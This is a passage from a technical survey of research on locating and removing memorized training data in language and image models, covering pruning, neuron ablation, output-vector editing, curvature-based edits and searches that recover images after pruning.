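BalancedSubnet stopped the model from reproducing most of the sequences and raised perplexity by 17%, compared with 39% for Hard Concrete. In the smaller Pythia model, BalancedSubnet lowered the share of reproduced sequences from 53.5% to 9.1% and raised perplexity by 5%.

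Sakarvadia and colleagues conclude that removing weights works better than removing neurons, probably because it is more precise. The table only partly supports this. Subnet removes weights without a penalty, and it damaged the model more than Activations or Hard Concrete did. Adding the penalty lowered perplexity from 29.4 to 22.7, so much of BalancedSubnet's advantage seems to come from taking other text into account. The penalty is not enough by itself, since the greedy search also has one and did the most damage. However, that search is so slow that Sakarvadia and colleagues ran it with only one setting.

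BalancedSubnet removed roughly 2% to 10% of the weights in the Pythia models, while most other weight methods removed less than 0.01%, so its success also isn't evidence that memorized text occupies a small part of the model. Many of the weights it removed may do nothing important, because large networks usually tolerate some pruning.

The largest difference from DEL is that the methods deleted all the sequences together. No memorized text remained as a control, so the experiment tests whether the methods can separate a set of memorized texts from ordinary language, but not whether they can separate one memorized text from another. Replacing the random sequences in BalancedSubnet's objective with other memorized ones would turn it into a search for a single text, but Sakarvadia and colleagues did not try this.

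#### Attention heads

DEL and its five methods cover only feed-forward neurons, but Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro show that attention heads also matter for memorization. They trained on/off switches for GPT-2 XL's heads to remove as many as possible without raising the loss on Wikipedia text. This removed 729 of the 1,200 heads. Given 32-token openings, the model then reproduced 473 sequences, down from 5,540. Its perplexity on other Wikipedia text improved from 10.1 to 9.2.

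Removing 729 random heads left even fewer memorized sequences (330) but raised perplexity to 147. A model that can no longer predict text also can't reproduce memorized text, so a low count of memorized sequences means little without a test of general ability. The only such test here is the benchmark that guided the choice of heads.

### What the controls for "privacy neurons" measured

Studies of personal data have mostly used general text as the control. *DEPN* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "privacy neurons" for neurons associated with private information. Wu and colleagues trained BERT on emails from the energy company Enron and scored neurons with a version of the knowledge-neuron method that handles several tokens at once. They then set to zero the neurons that were among the highest-scoring for the most private items.

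Exposure, the measure of recall used here, is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible telephone numbers minus the base-2 logarithm of the true one's rank among them. Each one-point drop puts the true telephone number twice as far down the ranking. Zeroing 200 neurons chosen for 20 telephone numbers lowered their average exposure from 15.7 to 9.8, which moves a typical one about 60 times further down. Zeroing 200 random neurons lowered it to 12.5, more than half as large a drop. A BERT model that had never seen the emails had an exposure of 1.6, so much of the memory remained in either case.

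The side effects looked small at first, with perplexity on held-out emails rising from 3.07 to 3.11. But for 1,000 telephone numbers, Wu and colleagues had to zero 2,000 neurons. Perplexity then rose to 3.81, while exposure fell only from 8.32 to 8.03. Perplexity on held-out emails also doesn't measure whether deleting one person's number leaves another person's intact.

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Learnable Privacy Neurons Localization in Language Models*, trained Hard Concrete masks with a loss term to preserve predictions of general text. The maskable units include attention-layer outputs as well as feed-forward neurons. On European human-rights cases, they had to mask about 3.5% of the units in GPT-Neo to bring accuracy on personal details close to zero, but accuracy on general information began to fall once they masked more than 2%.

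They settled on a compromise between the two. In the 125-million-weight model, accuracy fell from 31.9% to 18.1% on personal details, but also from 59.1% to 50.2% on other information from the same texts. The compromise worked better in the 1.3-billion-weight model, where accuracy fell from 63.3% to 20.0% on personal details and from 80.0% to 74.7% on the other information.

The selected units overlapped strongly for details of the same kind, such as two sets of dates, and less for details of different kinds. Chen and colleagues call this specificity, but the units are specific to a category rather than to one memorized example. Addresses disappeared together in DEL in a similar way.

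Selecting neurons that many private items share makes such overlap more likely. *Understanding and Mitigating Cross-lingual Privacy Leakage via Language-specific and Universal Privacy Neurons* (2025) deliberately chooses neurons that score consistently high across private samples, then separates those that all languages share from those specific to one language. This method may help reduce leaks in general, but it is not designed to remove a single record.

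### Changing what a neuron writes

In June 2026, Hakimi and colleagues proposed output vector editing, a different way to limit collateral damage. The method changes a neuron's output vector but leaves its activation alone. In principle, this can cancel the neuron's contribution to predicting one word while preserving its other effects.

Suppose the model has memorized the sentence about Lily's red kite. The edit proceeds as follows:

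1. Choose a position in the continuation where the next word is not a very common one, such as "kite".
2. Find up to five feed-forward layers whose output favors this word at that position, and take the five neurons in each that contribute most to the model's state.
3. Keep only the neurons whose output vectors have "kite" among the 50 tokens they favor most or least.
4. Change these output vectors so that they push against "kite".

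Let eₜ be the vector for the target word and δ the change that the method requests in the neuron's push toward it. The change Δv to the output vector then minimizes

(Δv · eₜ − δ)² + Σ (Δv · e_w)²

where the sum runs over all other words w. The first term asks for the requested change, and the second penalizes changes to every other word. In the model OLMo-7B, an output vector has 4,096 numbers and the vocabulary about 50,000 tokens, so an edit generally can't satisfy all these demands at once. It achieves only a fraction c of the requested change, and c depends on the word.

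Hakimi and colleagues request a push in the opposite direction that is 20 times as strong as the original. A neuron that supported the word then has

new push = (1 − 21c) · old push

The new push is −3.2 times the old one if c = 0.2, but 0.58 times if c = 0.02. In the second case, the edit weakens the push less than ablation would, since ablation reduces it to zero. In their tests with one edited position, every passage with a typical c below 0.05 remained recoverable.

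An edit can therefore suppress a word even if the edited neurons contributed little to the model's original prediction of it, similar to the earlier case where neuron 3 subtracts points from text A. So a successful edit is weaker evidence of where the text is stored than a successful ablation.

#### Results

The June version reported a success rate of up to 87.9% on 6,831 memorized sequences from OLMo-7B, 2.7 times the rate for ablating the same neurons. A later revision corrects the test set. The original search had given the model the true earlier tokens at each step. When the model had to generate the continuations by itself, it reproduced only 634 of the 6,831 sequences nearly word for word. DEL's second condition guards against the same mistake.

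The revised method can edit several positions in a passage. After each edit, it chooses the next position by weighing the expected suppression against the size of the change. Hakimi and colleagues counted a passage as recoverable if any of 21 generated outputs came close to it. They also collected other sentences in which the model had correctly predicted one of the edited words, and measured how often it got that word wrong after the edits. They compared the method with REVS, an earlier method that also edits output vectors.

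| Method | Vector changes per passage | Passages still recoverable | Same words now wrong elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing, one position | 3 | 64% | 7% |
| Editing, at most 5 changes | 5 | 24% | 19% |
| Editing, at most 20 changes | 19 | 2% | 53% |
| Ablating the neurons from the 5-change edit | 5 | 72% | 5% |
| REVS | 376 | 32% | 4% |

Editing suppressed far more passages than ablating the same neurons. It changed predictions on random text less than ablation did, but caused about four times as many errors on the edited words. Editing concentrates the damage on the targeted words instead of spreading it across everything the neuron does. After a strong edit against "kite", for example, the model may also fail to produce "kite" in an unrelated sentence. This damage barely shows up in standard tests, and the five-change edit changed scores on three of them by less than 0.4 percentage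 points.

Damage also builds up when earlier edits are left in place as new ones are made. After edits for 50 passages, with at most five changes per passage, perplexity on Wikipedia text had risen by 1.3 from 16.6. After 100 passages, the increase averaged 53 and ranged from 1.5 to 108 depending on the order in which the same passages were edited. REVS raised perplexity by 2.1 on average but left 26% of the passages recoverable, compared with 4% for the other edits.

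The advantage over REVS did not hold in three other models. In OLMo-1B, for example, 90% of the passages were still recoverable after at most five changes, compared with 36% after REVS.

Unlike DEL, none of these tests uses other memorized passages as controls. A memorized passage that contains an edited word seems particularly at risk, because one wrong word can end a recitation. Hakimi and colleagues also claim only to suppress a passage after a known opening, not to delete it.

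## Does removal erase the example or block one route to it?

A deletion method can do well on DEL and still leave the memorized text in the weights, because DEL prompts the model only with the text's original opening. The information in the weights that lets the network reproduce an example (storage) is distinct from the route by which a particular input makes it do so (access). Ablating a neuron on that route stops recall from that input, whether or not the information is gone.

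In the most direct test, Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (*Finding Dori*, 2026) took Stable Diffusion image generators from which pruning had apparently removed memorized images and searched for other inputs that would bring the images back. Dominik Hintersdorf and Lukas Struppek had also led the NeMo study, so they were testing their own method.

### Wanda pruning

Besides NeMo, which switches off a few cross-attention neurons per prompt, the test covered a method that removes single weights from feed-forward layers. Chavhan, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), in *Memorized Images in Diffusion Models share a Subspace that can be Located and Deleted*, adapted it from Wanda, a technique for shrinking language models. Wanda scores the weight that connects input j to output i as

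score(i, j) = |Wᵢⱼ| · ‖hⱼ‖

where hⱼ lists the values of input j over a set of prompts and ‖hⱼ‖ is the length of that list. A weight of 0.5 on an input of length 8 scores 4, and a weight of 2 on an input of length 1 scores 2.

Chavhan and colleagues delete high-scoring weights, whereas Wanda normally deletes those with the lowest scores. For each output, they find the 1% of weights that score highest on a set of memorized prompts, then set to zero those that score higher than they would with an empty prompt.

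Chavhan and colleagues drew ten sets of ten prompts from the 500 known to cause copying. Their method selected very similar weights for each set, and pruning the weights selected for one set also reduced copying for prompts outside it. They concluded that memorized images share one small region of the model, which differs from the first view, in which each example has its own neurons. The region may not be specific to memorization. Because the method compares these prompts with an empty prompt, it could select weights that respond strongly to any caption, and the sets would then overlap for that reason alone.

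They also reported that pruned models resist extraction. They fine-tuned a model on data in which 100 images appeared 50 times each. An attack found eight memorized images before pruning and none after. But the attack generates many images from each prompt and looks for near-identical ones, so it tests only whether the prompts still produce memorized images.

### Searching for another input

In Stable Diffusion, a separate text encoder turns the prompt into a text embedding, a list of 59,136 numbers, and the image generator works only from that embedding. Most possible embeddings match no prompt that anyone could type.

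Kowalczuk and colleagues started from the embedding of the original caption and adjusted it in small steps to make the pruned model better at recovering the deleted image from noise, while keeping the model's weights fixed. After 50 steps, they generated ten images from different seeds and counted the memorized image as reproducible if at least one scored above 0.7 on a copy-detection model. The table gives the share of verbatim memorized images that were reproducible.

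| Model | Pruning | Original caption | After the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.4 | NeMo | 20% | 99% |
| Stable Diffusion v1.4 | Wanda | 0% | 72% |
| Stable Diffusion v2.0 | NeMo | 6% | 100% |
| Stable Diffusion v2.0 | Wanda | 0% | 53% |

The v2.0 results rest on only 32 images, and NeMo needed stronger settings there to stop the copying in the first place.

After NeMo, a single optimization step on the caption's embedding brought back 73% of the images in v1.4, so a slight change to the embedding gets around the missing neurons. Recovery was slower after Wanda, with 18% of the images back after ten steps and 49% after 25. Starting from random numbers instead of the caption made little difference by step 50, when 99% of the images were back for NeMo and 78% for Wanda.

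A search restricted to real words failed to bring back any image. Pruning may therefore be adequate protection where users can only type prompts, but not for a model whose weights are public, because anyone can feed the generator any embedding.

### Does the search supply the image itself?

Because the search uses the deleted image as its target, the embedding it finds might supply the image rather than retrieve it from the model. An embedding has 59,136 numbers, while the compressed image that the generator produces has only 16,384. Kowalczuk and colleagues showed that an embedding can supply an image this way when they used 1,000 search steps to make the model reproduce, almost perfectly, 100 everyday photographs that it had not memorized.

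A successful search is therefore evidence of storage only if it takes less effort than it would for an image the model had not memorized. The search reproduced at most 2% of unmemorized images after 50 steps, 8% after 100 and 25% after 150. Their average similarity passed the threshold only after about 500 steps, ten times the limit in the main experiment.

Two further checks support the control. Kowalczuk and colleagues searched for embeddings of images that the model had generated from ordinary captions, and the search took about 200 steps even though the model can produce these images. They also kept the length of the embedding below the smallest value they found for any real text. Under this limit, the search still recovered memorized images from the pruned model within 50 steps, while other images took 10,000.

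The best control would be a model trained without the deleted images, as in the leave-one-out definition, but training one would be very expensive. Even without that control, a gap between 2% and 72% or 99% at equal effort is hard to explain unless the pruned weights still contain much of the image.

### What many routes to one image show

Kowalczuk and colleagues go further and conclude that memorization in these models is not local. They base this on how widely the successful embeddings are spread, how differently those embeddings activate the network, and how little overlap there is between the weights that different pruning methods select for removal.

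A search based on activations can select different neurons for different inputs even when the image they produce is stored in one place. Suppose one block of a network stores an image and produces it whenever the signal 2x + y is at least 4, where x and y are two features of the input. The image's caption has x = 2 and y = 0.5, which gives a signal of 4.5. Removing the connection from x lowers the signal to 0.5, so the caption no longer produces the image, but an input with x = 0 and y = 4 still does. The two inputs are far apart and activate different neurons, so the search would select x for the caption and y for the other input.

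Kowalczuk and colleagues ran 100 searches for embeddings that produce one memorized image, each from a random starting point. All 100 succeeded within 50 steps. The embeddings they found were fairly close to their starting points and slightly more spread out than those points. The image can therefore be reached from outside the neighborhood of its caption, so a method that blocks only that neighborhood will fail. But the result doesn't show which weights hold the image, since inputs from all over the space could rely on the same weights.

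They then fed the 100 embeddings to the model with identical starting noise and measured how much the activations differed. In NeMo's layers, the activations differed about as much as they did for 100 captions of different memorized images. In Wanda's layers, they differed only slightly less. This is nearly inevitable for NeMo's neurons, because their output depends only on the text embedding.

In layers that work on the image directly, however, such as the queries in self-attention, the activations differed much more between different images than between routes to the same image, and this difference grew in deeper layers. Kowalczuk and colleagues consider this unsurprising, because different images need different activations. The same pattern would also appear if many routes led to a common store, so we can't settle the question from the activations.

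The disagreement between selected weights is most relevant to pruning. Kowalczuk and colleagues measured the overlap between the weights selected for two embeddings by dividing the number selected for both by the number selected for either. If each selection has 100 weights and 60 are the same, the overlap is 60/140 = 0.43. For Wanda, the overlap between embeddings of the same image was below 0.6 in most layers. For NeMo, it was about 0.6 in the first layer and above 0.8 elsewhere, but three of the seven layers counted as perfect overlap because NeMo selected nothing in them.

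These overlaps were only slightly higher than those between different images. If each image had its own weights and the methods found them, the overlap should be high for the same image and low between different images. Chavhan and colleagues saw a similar overlap between sets of prompts and took it as evidence of a common location. The two papers draw opposite conclusions about locality, but both interpretations imply that the selected weights are not specific to one image.

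None of this contradicts Hintersdorf and colleagues' account of NeMo, in which the neurons it finds trigger the copying and other parts of the network carry it out. Switching off those neurons leaves the other parts intact, so another input can still trigger the copying. The stronger claim, that switching off the neurons deletes the image, is therefore wrong. It is still unknown whether the other parts store each image in a small region of the network, and Kowalczuk and colleagues acknowledge that they tested pruning only in the layers that existing methods search.

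### Pruning more

If pruning blocks one route at a time, five rounds were not enough to block them all. Kowalczuk and colleagues ran NeMo five times, each time searching for new embeddings and switching off the neurons that NeMo found for them. After the fifth round, a new search still recovered 99% of the images. Some of the new embeddings produced copies even though NeMo no longer detected any memorization for them.

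Heavier pruning with Wanda did work, but it reduced image quality. Removing 5% of the weights in the targeted layers instead of 1% lowered the share recovered by the search from about 72% to 8%, and removing 10% lowered it to 1%. FID, a standard measure of image quality for which lower is better, rose from 14.4 in the original model to 25.5 with 5% removed and 37.3 with 10%. The damage was especially clear for rephrased versions of the memorized captions. For instance, a model that has lost a memorized picture of a woman at a podcast microphone may also have become worse at drawing women.

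The second view predicts this, since the weights involved in copying also seem to help with ordinary subjects. But it is a weak test of that view, because Wanda's score, like most of the search methods for text, does not penalize collateral damage.

### Fine-tuning the whole model

As an alternative, Kowalczuk and colleagues trained all the weights of the image generator against many routes at once:

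1. They used NeMo to generate variants of each memorized image, with the same subject but different details.
2. They searched for an embedding that made the current model copy the image.
3. They trained the model to produce the variants from that embedding.
4. At the same time, they trained it on ordinary captioned images to preserve its general ability.

The procedure repeated the search in every epoch, so the model kept training on new embeddings that still produced the memorized images. After five epochs, a 50-step search from the captions recovered only 2% of the images in v1.4 and 6% in v2.0. For the 112 verbatim memorized images in v1.4, the procedure took about two and a half hours on one graphics processor.

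Image quality, measured by FID, improved slightly in v1.4, from 14.4 to 13.6. But two models that predict human preferences ranked the images below those of both the original model and the NeMo version. Another round of training on 80,000 ordinary images closed most of the gap with the original, and the search then recovered 3%.

A search starting from random embeddings recovered 4% of the images after 50 steps but 29% after 100. For images that the original model had not memorized, a 100-step search recovered 8%, though it started from captions. Some trace of the memorized images therefore seems to have survived. When Kowalczuk and colleagues also used 100-step searches during training, the 100-step test recovered only 5%. How thoroughly the method removes an image thus depends on how extensive the searches during training are.

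They take the success of this method as evidence that removal requires changes throughout the model. But changing every weight doesn't show that every weight held part of the image. The training and pruning also had different objectives, much as OracleGrad differed from the other methods in LACUNA.

Other results suggest that the objective matters a lot. SISS, an existing unlearning method that also fine-tunes the whole image generator but does not train against such embeddings, left 39% of the images recoverable. Training on ordinary images alone left 98% recoverable. Low-rank updates, which restrict each layer to a few directions of change, failed to remove the images even after 50 epochs with the new objective. This is some evidence that removal needs extensive changes, but it is not evidence about location because the updates were spread over many layers. A more informative experiment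 would apply the same training to a small set of chosen weights.

### Stopping copies without changing any weight

In *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings*, Kim and No (2026) stopped a caption from producing a copy of its training image without changing the generator. Stopping the copy therefore does not prove that the image is gone from the generator.

The text encoder always produces 77 vectors. In v1.4, it fills the unused places after a short caption by repeating the end-of-text marker, whose vector summarizes the whole caption. The captions known to cause copying are all shorter than 40 tokens, so the generator receives more than 30 near-copies of this summary.

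Kim and No set different vectors to zero and compared the result with the model's original image. Average similarity was still 0.42 after they zeroed the vectors for the caption's own words, but only 0.07 after they zeroed the repeated vectors. They then filled the unused places with exclamation marks and zeroed the one remaining summary vector, which reduced similarity to 0.08 and hardly changed image quality. The fix was less complete on the broader set of 500 captions, where similarity averaged 0.39.

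No weight in the generator changed, so everything it had stored was still there. Copying from the original caption can therefore fall without anything being erased, and the same must be true when pruning causes the fall. The result may also help explain which neurons NeMo selects. NeMo averages each neuron's activation over the prompt's tokens, so the repeated summary probably has a large influence on the selection when captions are short.

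Kim and No also argue that this padding, rather than duplicates in the training data, explains why exact copies are rare in v2.1, whose encoder uses a neutral filler. The two versions also differ in their training data, so the comparison alone can't establish this.

### Memorized directions in added weights

A memory can be spread over many neurons and still be separable from the rest of the model. In *Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied LoRAs, small sets of added weights that teach an image generator a new style or character from a few pictures. LoRAs can memorize some of their training pictures, and users often share LoRAs without the training pictures.

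In each layer, the method splits the added weights into channels. A channel responds to one direction in the layer's input and writes along one direction in its output. Its score measures how well both directions fit the K strongest directions of the original model:

score = cos²(input angle) · cos²(output angle)

The method removes channels that score below K²/(mn), the average score of a random channel in a layer with m outputs and n inputs. With K = 300 and m = n = 1,000, the threshold is 0.09. The method would therefore keep a channel at 45 degrees on both sides, which scores 0.25, and remove one at 80 degrees on both sides, which scores about 0.001.

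To test the idea, Yu and colleagues trained LoRAs on data that included 50 pictures repeated 50 times. When they kept only the high-scoring channels, the generated images' similarity to these pictures fell to the level of the model without the LoRA, and the images looked as good as before. Keeping only the low-scoring channels left the similarity high and made the images look worse. The filter removed only part of the similarity on a copy-detection measure, lowering the average from 0.76 to 0.54 for one LoRA trained on Pokémon pictures.

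This qualifies the claim that memorization is not local. Memorization may not be confined to particular neurons or weights but still be concentrated in certain directions. However, the evidence so far concerns weights added to a known model. The original model serves as a reference for what is general, like the control model of Huang and colleagues, but nobody has such a reference for the images that Stable Diffusion memorized in its original training. The filter also removes what the LoRA has memorized as a group and can't select one picture.

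### How far this applies to language models

Kowalczuk and colleagues tested only image generators. They cite relearning tests on language models as related work, but those tests change the weights through further training, as in LACUNA. Searching for embeddings leaves the weights fixed, so whatever it recovers must come from the existing model or from the search itself.

Like the DEL tests, the Pythia tests by Sakarvadia and colleagues prompted the model only with the original opening, so they can't distinguish erasing an example from blocking one route to it. The extraction tests on NULLs come closer to the standard set here because they used optimized prompts and compared the results with those of a model that was not trained on the books.

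The figures may not carry over to text. The search needs hundreds of steps to make the model produce an unfamiliar image, which made it possible to separate what the model stored from what the search supplied. A ten-digit telephone number contains only about 33 bits of information, and an embedding with thousands of values could easily supply all of it. For short secrets, the search might therefore succeed about as quickly whether or not the model had seen them, and the comparison would show little. It should work better for long passages, provided that the control passages are equally long and hard to guess.

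## Can memorization be separated as a whole when single examples cannot?

Several methods, such as BalancedSubnet and the LoRA filter, remove many memorized examples at once while largely preserving the model's general ability. Their success suggests that some neurons or weight directions are used mainly for memorization, but it doesn't show that each memorized example has its own.

For example, suppose two neurons are active only on memorized images. The score for "frog" is the sum of their activations, and the score for "ship" is the first activation minus the second.

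| Memorized image | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Score of its memorized label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, labeled "frog" | 1 | 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| B, labeled "ship" | 1 | −1 | 1 − (−1) = 2 |

Ablating both neurons erases both labels and harms nothing else. Ablating either one lowers both scores to 1, so neither neuron belongs to A alone. But subtracting the average of the two activations from each of them deletes only A. A's activations both become 0, while B's stay the same because their average is zero. This edit removes a direction (a fixed combination of neurons) rather than a single neuron.

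### A rule and its exceptions

The clearest evidence for a separate group of memorizing neurons comes from networks that learn an exact rule along with exceptions to it. In *To grok or not to grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 97, so that 60 + 50 gives 13. The training data contained half of the 9,409 possible pairs, and 35% of these had random answers. A network with 500 hidden neurons learned nearly all the wrong answers and still got almost all new pairs right. There were about 1,650 wrong answers, more than three for every neuron, so the network could not have used a separate neuron for each one.

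In this task, researchers know what a neuron that computes the rule looks like. Each neuron has one weight for every possible first number, second number and answer. In a rule neuron, all three lists of weights rise and fall like a wave as the number goes from 0 to 96. For numbers m and n and a possible answer q, the neuron's contribution then includes a term proportional to

cos(2πf(m + n − q)/97)

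where f is the frequency of the neuron's wave. If q is the right answer, the cosine equals 1 at every frequency, so the contributions of different neurons add up. For a wrong q, the cosines differ between frequencies and mostly cancel.

To measure how closely a neuron fits this pattern, Doshi and colleagues split each list of weights into waves of different frequencies. If sⱼ is the share of the list's total squared size at frequency j, the inverse participation ratio is

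IPR = Σⱼ sⱼ²

A single pure wave has an IPR of 1, and a list spread evenly over 97 frequencies has an IPR of about 0.01. The neuron's score is the average IPR of its three lists. The trained network had two distinct groups of neurons, one with high scores and one with low scores.

They then removed neurons one at a time, starting with the lowest scores. Accuracy on the wrongly labeled pairs fell steadily, while accuracy on new pairs and on correctly labeled training pairs stayed high. When they started with the highest scores instead, the network lost the rule but still gave the memorized wrong answers. Without this reverse test, the first result could simply mean that memorized labels are fragile, as in the earlier example of the truck labeled "frog". Here, the low-scoring neurons produced the wrong answers with little help from the rest.

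Unlike the greedy search by Maini and colleagues, this method needs no list of the mislabeled items, because the score depends only on the weights. But it requires a description of what the rule looks like inside the network, and nobody has one for ordinary language. The separation may also depend on spare capacity. The rule needs only 49 frequencies, so a network with 500 neurons has many neurons left over. In Du and colleagues' addition experiment, by contrast, a neuron that responded to ordinary sums also carried an exception.

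Training can change the size of the memorizing group. With strong enough weight decay, which pushes all weights toward zero during training, low-scoring neurons almost disappeared, and the network then gave the true answers for the mislabeled pairs. Batch normalization, which rescales each neuron's output, left the memorizing neurons in place but reduced their output.

### Switching between two kinds of answer

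Huang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-Level Differentiation of Memorization and Generalization in Large Language Models*, looked for a similar division in GPT-2 and Llama 3.2. They designed two tasks in which a memorized answer competes with one that the model can work out:

- In the inference task, a prompt might state that Rose is an eagle, that Rose is crimson and that Vicky is an eagle, and then ask for Vicky's color. The context implies "crimson", but the training data may have linked Vicky to "red".
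- In the addition task, the model adds four numbers. If the last two form one of ten special pairs, the training data give an arbitrary code instead of the sum.

They stopped training when a model gave both memorized and inferred answers. They then made small changes to prompts, such as swapping the first two numbers, and collected pairs in which one version produced the memorized answer and the other the inferred one. With these pairs, they could compare activations on nearly identical inputs. The "neurons" they compared are entries of the state vector after each feed-forward layer, so each combines the output of many feed-forward neurons. The activations for the two kinds of answer differed little in the early layers and more in the later ones.

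To steer the model, they selected the 5% or 10% of entries most strongly correlated with the kind of answer and shifted each by a multiple of its average difference. As a control, they shifted random entries by the same amounts. The table shows how often a model that would have given a memorized answer switched to the inferred one.

| Model | Task | Selected entries | Random entries |
|---|---|---|---|
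| GPT-2 | inference | 83.7% | 8.4% |
| GPT-2 | addition | 70.3% | 6.3% |
| Llama 3.2 | inference | 65.9% | 73.2% |
| Llama 3.2 | addition | 92.3% | 0% |

In three of the four cases, the choice of entries clearly mattered. In the fourth, Llama on the inference task, random shifts worked slightly better than targeted ones, which suggests that almost any disturbance could make the model rely on the context. Steering from inferred to memorized answers was generally harder and succeeded 36% to 68% of the time.

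Entries selected on the addition task also worked on the inference task in 65.9% of attempts, but entries selected on the inference task worked on the addition task in only 15.4%. So the two tasks share part of whatever separates the two kinds of answer, but probably not all of it.

These results show that a model's activations differ depending on which kind of answer it is about to give, and that changing the activations can switch the answer. They provide little evidence about storage, because the intervention leaves the weights unchanged. The special number pairs also recur with many different partners during training, which makes them more like the backdoors in TinyMem than like single memorized examples. The shift is an average over all memorized answers, so it can't be used to select one of them.

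Verbatim recall also seems to have a shared component. Eichin and colleagues found that training a model on one frequently repeated sequence changed the weights in a direction that also helped it predict other frequent sequences. Early in training, most of this overlap came from attention in the lower layers. The single head that can stop most recall in the 1-billion-weight Pythia model is in the first layer. Without it, the model reproduced only six of the 64 memorized sequences, while the loss on control text rose by about 0.25. Because so many texts depend on this head, it is a good target for reducing memorization in general but not for deleting a single text.

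### Weight directions that few examples use

*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) used loss curvature, rather than a search for particular neurons, to separate memorization from general ability. Curvature measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights move from their trained values in a given direction. The loss on a single memorized example rises very sharply in some directions, because a small change to the weights can destroy an exact memory.

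A weight direction that affects only one memorized example can have higher curvature for that example than a shared direction does, yet lower curvature when averaged over the training set. Suppose a model has 10,000 training examples. Moving the weights in one direction affects all of them, with a curvature of 1 for each, so the average is 1. Moving them in another direction affects only one memorized example, with a curvature of 100, so the average is 100/10,000 = 0.01. Removing the directions that are flattest on average should therefore remove memorized content and leave shared abilities intact.

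#### The edit

A model with billions of weights has far too many directions to measure separately, so Merullo and colleagues used an approximation called K-FAC. It treats each weight matrix W as a sum of components, each of which reads from one direction of the layer's input and writes to one direction of its output:

W = Σᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ

Here vⱼ is an input direction, uᵢ is an output direction and Cᵢⱼ is the strength of the component. The estimated curvature of a component is λᵢμⱼ, where μⱼ is the average squared activation along vⱼ and λᵢ is the average squared gradient along uᵢ. A component therefore has high curvature if its input is often active and the model's predictions are sensitive to its output.

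The edit keeps the components with the highest curvature until they account for a chosen share of the total curvature, and sets the others to zero. Suppose the λ values are 4 and 1 and the μ values are 5 and 1. The four products are 20, 5, 4 and 1, which sum to 30. The first component is enough to keep at least 60%, because 20/30 is about 67%. Keeping at least 80% requires the first two.

Merullo and colleagues estimated the curvature from about 20 million tokens of ordinary training text. They edited two of the three feed-forward matrices in layers 23 to 25 of OLMo-2 7B, keeping 60% of the curvature. The method doesn't need a list of texts to forget, although they used known memorized sequences to choose the layers and settings. They compared it with BalancedSubnet, which trained on such a list, and with a simpler edit that keeps a matrix's strongest components, as measured by singular values,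 without using any data.

| Edit | Memorized web text still recited exactly | Memorized quotations still recited exactly | Perplexity on other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |
| Curvature | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| Singular values | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |

The historical quotations are the best test of group separation, because none of the methods was trained or tuned on them. The curvature edit still suppressed most of them, so they must depend on some of the same rarely used directions as the memorized web text. BalancedSubnet generalized much less well from the texts on its list to the quotations.

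The simpler edit did about equally well in this model, so the results don't show that curvature is needed to find these directions. Curvature had a clearer advantage in an image classifier trained with 10% wrong labels. The curvature edit lowered the share of wrong labels the classifier reproduced from 81.6% to 3.5% and raised its accuracy on new images from 67.0% to 71.7%. The classifier then gave the true label for 66.5% of the mislabeled images, compared with 58.9% after the edit based on singular values.

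Memorized text and other text activate the same directions, but to different degrees. At the input to layer 22 of the language model, activations along the flattest half of the directions were 23% stronger for memorized text than for other text.

#### What else the edit removed

Merullo and colleagues also measured how much of its original accuracy the language model kept on different kinds of task:

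| Task | Accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with much arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

In one word problem about sheep, the edited model reasoned correctly until the last step, where it added 20 + 80 + 160 to get 220. The edit hardly affected accuracy on common types of facts, such as a country's largest city, but reduced it much more on rarer types. Accuracy on naming companies' chief executives fell by 78%.

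A flat direction is therefore one that few examples use, whatever they use it for. Merullo and colleagues can't tell whether arithmetic gets worse because the model has memorized many sums or because exact calculation needs specialized directions that other text rarely uses. Either way, removing the flat directions removes useful abilities along with unwanted text.

They also don't claim that the memorized text is gone. When they shifted the position of the prompts, the average length of the exact match rose from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. In Goodfire's shorter account, *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, the team says the edit may be heavy-handed and may miss some memorized examples.

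### How the separation depends on layers and data

Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, tested the same idea in smaller networks, where they could calculate the relevant matrix exactly within each layer. Fisher information measures how sensitive a network's output is to changes in its weights. The matrix F for a dataset is the average of the matrices for its examples:

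F = (1/N) · Σᵢ Fᵢ

A direction that matters to only one of N examples shrinks by a factor of N in the average. Bernstein and colleagues kept only the part of a layer's weights along the k strongest directions of F.

One experiment used an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 plus 500 images of random noise, each with a random label. In the first layer, keeping only about 45 directions preserved nearly all the accuracy on photographs, but the network gave fewer than 30% of the noise images their memorized label. In the last layer, accuracy on both kinds of image rose together as more directions were kept, so no number of directions separated them.

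For a second network, 10% of the photographs had wrong labels. The separation now also depended on which images Bernstein and colleagues used to calculate F. In one of the last convolutional layers, the separation was clear when they used only correctly labeled images and much weaker when they included the mislabeled ones. Getting the best separation therefore requires knowing which labels are wrong, or at least having a set of correctly labeled images.

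They also measured how many examples contribute to each direction. If cᵢ is the contribution of example i, the participation ratio is

(Σᵢ cᵢ)² / (N · Σᵢ cᵢ²)

This equals 1 if all examples contribute equally and 1/N if only one does. In the first layer, photographs dominated the strongest directions and noise images dominated the weakest. But mislabeled and correctly labeled photographs contributed in a constant ratio across all directions. A mislabeled photograph of a truck still shows a truck, so the network probably processes it much like any other truck photograph and differs only in how it uses the result.

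### Removing the directions of one example

Bernstein and colleagues state that keeping the strongest directions of F doesn't let a network forget individual examples selectively. The average matrix shows that a direction matters to few examples, but not which ones. They therefore also tried removing the strongest directions of a single example's matrix, Fᵢ, from the weights. With ten classes, Fᵢ has at most nine directions with any effect, so removing nine is the most this method can do.

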